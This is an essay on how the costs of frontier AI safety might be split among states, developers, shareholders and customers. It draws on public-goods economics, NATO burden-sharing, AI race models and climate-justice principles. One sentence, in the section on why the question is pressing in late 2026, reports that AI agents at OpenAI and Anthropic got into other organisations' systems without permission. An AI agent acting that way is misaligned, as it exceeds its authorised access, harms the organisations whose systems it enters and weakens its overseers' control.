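# Sharing the Costs of AI Safety Among States and Developers

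## What the costs of AI safety are and who could bear them

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems of their time. In 2026 these are large models that write software, help with research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier developers are the companies that build them. AI safety is the work of lowering the risk that such systems do serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways nobody intended. A safety cost is anything that someone gives up to lower that risk, including money. A developer may also give up time, computing power and sales, and a government may have to give up secrets.

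Much of the protection from AI safety work goes to people who paid nothing for it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) therefore ask, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, whether safety is a public good, meaning that it is open to all and one person can use it without leaving less for others. If it is, ordinary buying and selling will not determine who pays.

People fear harms from AI ranging from cyberattacks and biological weapons to a loss of human control over AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent probability that AI destroys humanity.

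Others dispute how large the risk is and how hard it would be to remove. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make it very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and so probably a deal with China. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, describes the warnings as a sales pitch that the industry has used since 2019. This disagreement matters because the value of a safety measure depends on the size of the risk. Nobody has measured the risk or how much a delay would reduce it, but suppose a six-week delay removes one hundredth of it. If the risk is 10 per cent, the delay cuts the chance of disaster by one in a thousand; if the risk is one in a million,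 the delay cuts it by one in a hundred million.

### Five kinds of cost

Direct spending is the easiest cost to see. When the British government announced its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. Chatham House, the London think tank, points out that the major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's share prospectus. That is over $180 million a day, more than Britain committed for the full two years.

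Safety compute is computing power used for safety research or monitoring instead of serving customers or training a stronger model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers chips and access to advanced models. Others could not use the chips given to such a project, but the loss may be smaller than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes the argument that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before. If that multiple were ten, a developer that gave up half its chips would fall about three tenths of a step behind. This illustrative calculation leaves out the experiments that the missing chips would have run.

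A developer that delays training a model loses ground to its competitors. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

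UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued during the delay, while dozens of engineers moved from capability work to safety and security and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Their wages add direct spending to the cost of the delay. Existing products stayed on sale, so Anthropic risks a weaker position later but little loss of sales now. How much it gave up is hard to check because, as Tech Trenches fairly objects, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one.

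Customers bear a different loss when a developer withholds a finished model. Anthropic has held some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, improve. It also withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company a good part of a several-month lead. A business that would have used Mythos to find faults in its own software went without the tool for those four months, a loss that will not appear in any company's accounts.

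A developer or state that lets inspectors in gives up secrecy and sovereignty. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept any verification that requires third parties to have access to confidential model weights and training processes. A Chinese official could take that view with nothing to hide, because an inspector who can examine the weights may be able to copy them, or learn from the training process how to build a rival. Private companies have the same worry about their trade secrets. Inspection can also work against the security that some of the previous costs were meant to achieve. Anthropic delayed a model partly to secure its weights better, and close inspection requires giving someone access to them again.

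### Who writes the cheque and who pays in the end

Developers pay first for most of this, and the cost then falls on their shareholders. Anthropic, which began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors are legally obliged to weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the share sale, sets out that duty on its cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company also told investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue growth, and that its wider duties might lower the value of the shares. Anyone who bought at the offer price of $83 could therefore have known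 that some of the money might be spent on other people's safety.

Shareholders have little control over how much of the cost they bear, because the founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. It is not clear that they have lost anything so far. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise. The company can afford to spend something on safety. By Mowshowitz's reading, it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in the middle of 2026, but he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

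Customers face higher prices, slower service or delayed models. The states that host developers, chiefly the United States and China, may have to spend public money and may also lose strategic position. According to the ChinaTalk analysis, limits on American computing power would reduce the country's lead over China, which is about six or seven months, but probably not eliminate it.

Other states also bear costs, even those with no frontier developer. They may fund institutes, as Britain does, or wait longer for imported technology. Blomquist and colleagues list among the main difficulties that safety requirements might make it harder to reduce poverty. Future taxpayers, who have no vote on the matter, repay whatever a government borrows for safety today. They may also have to pay for damage if today's spending proves too small, since Anthropic warned that a catastrophe could exceed what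 the whole insurance industry can cover.

The party that first pays for a safety measure may not be the one that ultimately bears its cost. Economists call the final distribution of a cost its incidence. Suppose a law requires a developer to run a second model that monitors the first for misuse, and the chips and electricity cost $100 million a year. The developer raises its prices and recovers $60 million from customers, so its profit before tax falls by $40 million. If profits are taxed at 20 per cent, the treasury collects $8 million less and shareholders bear the remaining $32 million. Some of the customers are businesses that raise their own prices in turn, and some of those businesses operate in countries whose governments had no part in the law.

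How much of the cost of safety a developer can pass on to its customers depends largely on whether its rivals face the same cost. If the law binds all of them, they can all raise their prices. A developer that takes on the cost alone risks losing customers if it raises prices, especially the large ones. Two business clients supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), and clients of that size can bargain. Developers therefore have a commercial motive, apart from any concern for safety, to prefer a rule that binds everyone, because their customers would then pay more of the cost.

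### Burden-sharing and its neighbours

Burden-sharing divides a common cost among several parties according to a rule. It is easy to confuse with benefit-sharing, liability and redistribution because all four involve one party giving something to another. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose the AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues is created with a budget of $1 billion a year, and the United States, Britain, Qatar and Kenya join. They agree that the United States will pay $800 million, Britain $150 million, Qatar $45 million and Kenya $5 million. This is burden-sharing, because all four countries want the research done and the agreement sets how much each pays.

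Now American developers offer Qatar and Kenya cheap access to their best models, on condition that both adopt the project's safety rules. This is benefit-sharing, which gives other countries part of AI's gains, either as aid or, as here, in return for cooperation. Ho and colleagues suggest, as one of their more speculative ideas, that such access could give states a reason to join a system of international rules. Qatar gets cheap access even though it is rich, because the developers want its cooperation.

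A year later one of the developers carelessly releases a model, and criminals use it to shut down a British hospital's computers. The developer owes the hospital damages. This is liability, which requires whoever was at fault for a particular past harm to pay for it. Kenya, which paid its share of the project, owes nothing for the attack, and the damages go to a victim in a wealthy country.

Finally, Britain sends Kenya $50 million for rural schools because Kenya is poorer. This is redistribution, which means moving resources from those who have more to those who have less. Britain would have the same reason to send the money if AI did not exist, and the schools do not make AI safer.

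The four can overlap in practice. A formula that charges rich countries more redistributes money even when its only purpose is to fund a laboratory. Liability can also lower risk in advance, because a developer that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to spend on preventing them. This is one argument for keeping liability alongside any shared scheme. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault, and does not want compliance with a safety law to protect them from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and both think liability is not enough on its own. The limits of insurance support this view, because the threat of damages deters a company much less once the harm exceeds what it and its insurers could pay.

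Mixing up the four could let a developer that had contributed to the common laboratory argue, after the attack on the hospital, that it had already paid its share. Blomquist and colleagues have this kind of problem in mind when they insist that collective responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have the most power to make AI safe.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

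Few parties could pay for safety at the source. Companies in the United States and China do most frontier work, and most other governments depend on what those companies decide to sell. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents, which act on a computer by themselves, had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that on a single Saturday in September, the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, even if it meant somewhat less growth.

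Events since October have made the costs more concrete. Anthropic's stock market listing brought in outside shareholders who could lose money because of its caution. Within days, the company publicly committed to a training delay, although its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed their own flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

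A developer might also benefit from its rivals' safety work. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Yet the 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July described every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means to slow down together.

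## Why each state and company has reason to pay too little

The frontier employees who asked for a joint slowdown feared that anyone who slowed alone would be overtaken. A company or state may also decline to pay for safety because it will be protected anyway if somebody else pays. This reason is simpler and applies even where nobody is racing.

Economists sort goods by whether an owner can exclude others and whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Blomquist and colleagues give an example of each combination. An oil reserve is a private good because its owner can fence it off and using the oil depletes it. A satellite network is a club good because its owner can exclude people, but an additional user leaves no less for the others. Ocean fish are a common good because anyone may catch them and each catch reduces the stock. A stable climate is a public good because no one can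 be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. It is a global public good because it reaches every country.

AI safety involves more than one kind of good. The chips that run safety experiments are private goods. A new safety technique is a club good while its discoverer keeps it secret, but many developers can use it at once after it is published. The global public good is the lower chance of catastrophe. Free riding means enjoying that benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A country can free ride without ill will, simply because its finance ministry weighs the country's own costs against its own benefits.

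### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI disaster would cost the world $100 trillion and that governments can buy safety research in packages of $100 billion. One package lowers the chance of disaster by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $500 billion to the world. State A would bear 25 per cent of the loss, so the package is worth $125 billion to A, and A buys it alone. State B would bear 15 per cent, so the package is worth $75 billion to B, less than its price. B therefore waits, and gets its $75 billion of protection for free once A pays.

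The easiest work is now done, so another $100 billion would lower the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is still worth $200 billion to the world, twice what it costs. But it is worth only $50 billion to A and $30 billion to B, so nobody pays for it.

Even if A and B bought together, their joint benefit of $80 billion would not cover the $100 billion cost. The purchase is worthwhile for a group only if its members bear at least half of the world's expected loss. If every state joined and paid in proportion to its expected loss, which is only one of several ways to set the shares, each would receive a benefit worth twice what it paid. A small state that bears 5 per cent of the loss would pay $5 billion for a benefit of $10 billion. It would gain more by staying out, provided that the others went ahead without it.

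The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. The states in the example are a privileged group for the first $100 billion but not for the next. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might supply some AI safety in this way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They add that powers acting separately may provoke each other to race, which would undo part of the benefit.

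### Large allies and small ones

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, 1966) applied the same reasoning to NATO. If American forces deter an attack on any member, a small ally gets most of its protection without paying for it and so adds little. The paper therefore predicted that large members would spend a larger share of their income on defence. The figures for 1964 broadly fitted this prediction. The United States spent about 9 per cent of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg spent less than 2 per cent. Although the United States paid a disproportionate share, it still bought less defence than the alliance as a whole had reason to want, because it counted only its own benefit.

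NATO members, however, split the cost of shared airfields and pipelines by negotiated percentages, and the large members did not pay a disproportionate share. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended splitting the cost of each further unit of defence by agreed percentages. In the invented example, a rule that charged A 25 per cent of every package would cut its price for the unsold package to $25 billion. A would receive a benefit of $50 billion from that package, so it would vote to buy it.

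Later tests of the theory have had mixed results. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (1980) that the link between a member's size and its share of spending weakened after the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely more on conventional forces. Troops on a country's own border protect that country first, so it has more reason to pay for them. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer found in *Free-Riding in Alliances* (2015) that most of the smaller allies did free ride, but that a country's size did not explain how much.

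The same difference probably exists in AI safety. A government that hardens its own hospitals against AI-assisted cyberattacks keeps most of the benefit at home. Research on keeping a model under human control protects everybody, as a nuclear deterrent protects a whole alliance, so free riding is likely to be worse for that research.

### How contributions add up

In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett (2007) distinguishes public goods by how countries' separate efforts combine. Some depend on the total effort. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a tonne, for example, helps the climate equally whichever country does it. Others depend on the weakest effort, as with smallpox, which threatened every country until the last infected one had stopped it. Still others depend on the single best effort. One country that can deflect an asteroid protects all the others, but no one is protected if several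 countries each have only a half-built rocket.

Who pays depends on the type of good. If a good needs only one best effort, someone may volunteer to provide it, like State A. With a weakest-link good, rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for measures in poor ones. Where the total counts, everyone is tempted to contribute a little less, and the total ends up too low.

Discovering a safety technique looks like a single-best-effort problem, because once one laboratory finds it, the rest can copy it. But some safety work also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call entanglement, so its discoverer may have good commercial or military reasons not to publish. A published technique also protects nobody until developers use it, and at that stage the weakest link begins to matter.

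Suppose six developers each run a system that could independently cause a disaster. Five have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one, and the sixth has an 80 per cent chance. The chance that all six avoid disaster is about 76 per cent. Raising one of the careful developers to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point to that figure, while raising the careless one to 90 per cent adds nearly ten. A safety fund that could spend its money anywhere should therefore spend it on the careless developer, even though that developer may deserve it least.

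Model security is closer to a pure weakest-link good. A thief who wants the weights of a frontier model needs only one poorly guarded copy. If two companies have models of similar power, the better guarded company gains little from its extra security, so it might be sensible for it to pay for some of its rival's security instead.

Restraint is harder to classify. If each developer's speed adds to the danger, every slowdown helps and the total matters. But if the danger comes from whoever first builds a particular system, one determined developer can undo the benefit of everyone else slowing down. Barrett gives mutual restraint a separate chapter because it asks states to refrain from something rather than supply it. Whoever slows down may also fall behind those who don't, a drawback that research and locks mostly lack.

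### What safety is worth to one country

How far a state will go alone depends on how much it stands to lose. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider this question for the United States, counting only the interests of Americans alive today. They leave out future generations because counting all of them would justify extreme sacrifices by the living for tiny reductions in risk, which they think voters would never accept. They rely instead on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use.

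Shulman and Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. Treated as independent, these give a combined risk of at least 17 per cent over the century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a given person's risk of dying in a catastrophe is at least five ninths of the risk that one occurs. After allowing for people who die of something else first, they estimate that each American has about a 1 per cent risk per decade of dying in a global catastrophe, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

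AI alone accounts for a little under 0.6 per cent by the same method. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so removing one tenth of the AI risk would be worth nearly $6,000 to each American, or about $2 trillion to all 340 million. People in other countries would enjoy the same cut in risk, but an American cost-benefit analysis of this kind does not count their benefit. The inputs are the weakest part of this calculation. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three and acknowledge that the risk may be lower in this decade than in later ones.

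Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much a country should actually spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a person who divides income between consumption now and lowering a one-time risk of extinction. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. For a rough answer, Jones takes η as 0.01, δ as 1 per cent and v as 180, which is $10 million divided by average American consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three gives 1.8 per cent of GDP, or about $500 billion a year for the United States.

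The rough answer treats η as fixed, although each further dollar presumably achieves less than the one before. Jones's full model lets the returns diminish:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, leaving (1 − φ)δ₀. Each of N people spends x, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as they spend more. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best level falls to 8.3 per cent. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges, the average was above 8 per cent. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

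To check whether such sums are absurd, he compares them with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He does not claim that this was the right amount.

The optimal spending in the model is zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. With Jones's other baseline values, the cut-off is a risk of about 0.24 per cent over the decade. A government that thinks the risk is lower than that can refuse to spend without being selfish or irrational.

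The size of the country matters too, because a given cut in risk costs the same whoever pays for it. For a country with the same income per head and the same risk but a tenth of the population, the formula's best level of spending is zero if nobody else is paying. Its citizens value their lives just as highly, but each 1 per cent of their income buys only a tenth as much research. Ten such countries deciding separately would therefore spend nothing, although spending would be worthwhile if they acted as one. On the baseline figures, a country needs a little under a quarter of the original population before any spending is worthwhile.

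Jones's argument depends mostly on how much risk reduction a dollar buys, which nobody has measured. A reader of *AI Safety Remains Underfunded by More Than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for this number and worried that spending $100 billion a year might do net harm, given how often people in the field accuse each other of making things worse. Jones assumes a value and tests a range from no effect to nearly complete success. The range includes no negative effects, so the model cannot represent spending that increases risk.

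### What a race adds

The states in the invented example missed a bargain, but nobody took anything from State A as a result of its paying. A developer that spends on safety, however, may lose the market to a rival that did not. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this pressure. The models show what follows from an assumption, but they are not evidence that the assumption is true.

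In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built one of the earliest models of a race to develop AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. The teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's victory as with its own, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

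When two teams at full enmity know each other's skill and one is ahead by 0.3, the leader can keep its lead only with a safety level of 0.3 or less. If it chose more, the other team would cut its own safety almost to nothing to overtake it, because it would prefer even that gamble to losing. With the leader's safety at 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the team behind is less willing to gamble, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. Two teams that know they are exactly level choose no safety at all. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity can make disaster more likely, and were surprised to find that better information about each other's progress can too.

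In that model, each team's skill is given. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) replaces skill with computing power, which developers buy and split between performance and safety. A developer that uses an amount X of computing power on performance gets performance p = BX^β, and its chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Its odds of avoiding disaster are AX^α / p^θ, where X is now the computing power it uses on safety. The exponent θ represents the safety tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer loses by making a system safer. When θ is high, each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe.

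Governments often consider making chips more expensive or cheaper. In the model, when developers are identical, a higher chip price raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Doubling the computing power that a developer uses for both safety and performance multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the odds fall by 29 per cent, because the added performance increases the risk by more than the added safety reduces it. More expensive chips then make the world safer, because developers use less computing power for both purposes. If θ is 0.5, doubling improves the odds by 19 per cent, so more expensive chips do harm.

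Subsidies can backfire as well. Jensen and colleagues found that a modest subsidy for the more safety-conscious developer sometimes lowers overall safety, because its rival takes fewer precautions to keep up. A very large subsidy works better because it puts one developer so far ahead that the others can barely compete, which leaves that developer room to be careful. These results are patterns rather than proofs, since they come from solving a mathematical model numerically at many chosen values. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that a better AI model does not bring a bigger prize.

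A leader might instead share some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. Jensen and colleagues report that Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) modelled such a trade, drawing on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. In their model, the leader gains from the trade as long as the laggard is not too close behind. American frontier developers, who by Amodei's account are rarely more than a few months apart, may be too close.

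Some firms may keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, even when they expect the race to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, the race has a negative expected value for the firms in it, but they still take part. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an account from her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. A firm that drops out therefore loses its chance of winning and gains little protection.

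In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the prize from that of free riding. Gan considers three laboratories racing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses top human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each laboratory hurries because it wants to arrive first and because it ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others. Racing takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the three had to follow the single speed that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

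Gan estimates that the contest for the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of that difference in probability, and disregard for the danger to others accounts for the rest. If the racing risk is 25 per cent rather than 75, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into research. But the split suggests that a common fund for safety research would leave much of the problem in place, since it would not make the prize less attractive. In the same model, forcing every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power still leaves a 53.6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

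Models differ on how much one developer's caution slows its rivals. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals slow only part of the way, and that with a different kind of prize they might not reinforce the restraint at all. Both accounts give a developer another selfish reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

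Governments face the same pressure from other countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a leading country that is six months ahead of a follower, which gets about four fifths of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, those ideas run out, and the follower needs twelve months to catch up. This gives the leader limited room to be cautious alone.

If both countries pause, both gain, and part of the gain can pay for inspectors. Gan finds that a voluntary agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheated could break out faster each month, and deterring it takes more monitoring. In his example, the agreement can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32, and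 doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Monitoring is therefore itself a safety cost worth sharing. The calculation leaves out any value a state places on staying ahead for its own sake and the secrets it gives up to inspectors.

People may behave worse than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development, and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. An experimental game cannot show how a cabinet would behave, but this one suggests that the party in second place will be the hardest to persuade.

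### Fear and doubt

Some states and companies may still pay without an agreement. State A paid alone because it had enough to lose, and the same can happen in a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed at any moment. Safety advances at a steady rate regardless of their speed, and when the better of their two models gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

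Suppose that profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms ran at full speed, and that safety advances at half that speed. Keeping pace with safety then lowers each firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points. Both firms do better by holding back if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on the risk. At low risk, the firms race. At middling risk, either racing or holding back can be stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, and two selfish firms can hold back without a contract or government intervention.

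Ten per cent a year is a high risk. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, which worries many people, is for the total risk, not the risk in one year. But the firms in the model lose only money in a disaster, and managers who also value their own lives would hold back sooner. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before the other responds. This seems to conflict with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information makes races more dangerous. The findings probably differ because the teams in their model choose once and cannot react, whereas a firm that can watch its rival continuously can also respond to a breach.

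Some writers deny that racing is in anyone's self-interest. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that international cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would deliver most of the promised benefits at much smaller risk. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Those estimates matter a great deal, because someone who thinks the winner will probably be destroyed along with everyone else has no reason to copy a reckless rival just to avoid coming second.

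A government that thinks the risk is tiny will also refuse to pay, but it is not free riding. In the invented example, suppose a third state, C, would bear 25 per cent of the loss but believes that the opening package cuts the chance of disaster by 0.05 percentage points, not 0.5. By C's estimate, the whole world gains $50 billion from a package that costs $100 billion. C would reject it even if every other country had agreed to pay its share. A free rider in the same position wants the package bought and would accept a share if its refusal would prevent the purchase.

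A promise that others will pay, or a penalty for staying out, may bring in a free rider, but a party that doubts the risk needs evidence, or a payment for something else it values. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites research in which taxes fall short because developers disagree about the risk. Shulman and Thornley add that, other things being equal, those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. The party whose restraint matters most may therefore be a sincere doubter. Outsiders will have trouble recognising one, because free riders have reason to claim that they doubt the risk too.

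## Principles for dividing the costs fairly

Governments and companies can agree that a safety measure is worth funding but disagree about how to split the cost. At a meeting in Venice, leading Chinese and Western scientists called for global funds for research on AI safety and on verification, meaning ways to check what developers are doing. As Gardels reported in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wanted the funds to eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development, with money from states, philanthropists and corporations. They did not suggest how much each group should contribute.

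Philosophers have argued since the 1990s over who should pay for climate change, and the same question arises for AI safety. They mostly discuss four rules: the costs could fall on those who caused the problem, those who gained from it, those who can best afford to pay, or everyone equally.

### Those who create the risk pay

Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* builds on a rule that parents all over the world teach their children, that they should clean up their own mess. A party that imposes costs on others without their consent takes an unfair advantage of them. The people on the losing side may demand an end to the resulting inequality, so the party must carry extra burdens in future, at least as large as the advantage it took. Rich countries industrialised by releasing gases that harm everyone, and they kept most of the gains. Shue concludes that they should carry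 most of the burden of dealing with the damage.

A factory owner in 1850 could not have known what burning coal would do to the climate. Shue argues that this ignorance protects him from punishment, such as double damages, but not from paying for the harm he did. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, considers this too harsh on people who had no way of knowing, and would make them pay no more than they gained from the harmful activity.

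Caney also points out that the rule leaves some costs without a suitable payer. Some polluters are dead, some warming may have natural causes, and some polluters are so poor that paying would push them below a decent standard of living. He calls these costs the Remainder. Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, adds that states split, merge and change their borders, so a present government may have little connection with the one whose factories polluted.

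Shue's rule applies to past damage, whereas the "polluter pays" principle that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974 requires producers to include only the future costs of their pollution in their prices.

### Those who benefit pay

Suppose a thief puts stolen money in a bank and leaves the interest to a niece who knows nothing of the theft. Most people would say she should not keep the interest while the victim goes without. Page applies this reasoning to states. Some states used more than their fair share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, which was unjust to everyone else, and their present citizens still enjoy the resulting wealth. They should therefore give up some of that wealth until they have either repaired the injustice or have none of the benefit left.

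This argument applies even when the polluters are dead or did not know they were causing harm, because the payer need not have done anything wrong. Page (2012) defends it under the name "unjust enrichment" in *Give it up for climate change*. But he concedes in the earlier article that nobody can cleanly separate wealth that came from fossil fuels from wealth that countries would have built anyway. Some beneficiaries have also since become poor.

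A stranger objection is that today's Belgians would never have been born if Belgium had not industrialised, since different people would have met and had different children, so it is hard to say that industrialisation made any living Belgian better off. Page answers that the duty attaches to the benefits, wherever they now are, and that a state's existence does not depend on which individuals are its citizens.

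### Those who can afford it pay

Shue's other main principle is that when several parties must contribute to a common endeavour, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He doubts that anyone can derive this from something more basic, so he illustrates it with three parties whose yearly incomes are $9,000, $3,000 and $900. The poorest needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third of its income, the two richer parties still have plenty, but the poorest has only $600, which is too little to survive on. Shue therefore prefers a rate that rises with income.

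Caney reaches a similar rule by elimination. The Remainder is not the fault of anyone who could fairly pay for it, so somebody blameless will have to bear it. If the poor pay, they lose some of the little they have. If nobody pays, the victims of climate change bear the whole cost. The wealthy have the least reason to complain, because they can pay without giving up anything they reasonably need.

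Page objects that two countries can be equally rich after behaving very differently. In 2006, income per head was about $35,500 in Australia and $32,300 in Germany. Yet Germany's emissions since 1900 were about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each of its present inhabitants, compared with 580 in Australia. A rule based only on wealth would charge each Australian slightly more than each German. Caney's version partly meets this objection, because it requires more from people whose wealth came about unjustly than from others who are equally wealthy.

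### Everyone pays the same

The argument for charging everyone equally is that all people have equal standing and each has one life to lose in a catastrophe. Anyone who wants to charge one person more than another must therefore give a reason. If the parties cannot agree on a reason, each person should pay the same amount. Under this rule, negotiators also avoid disputes about history or blame.

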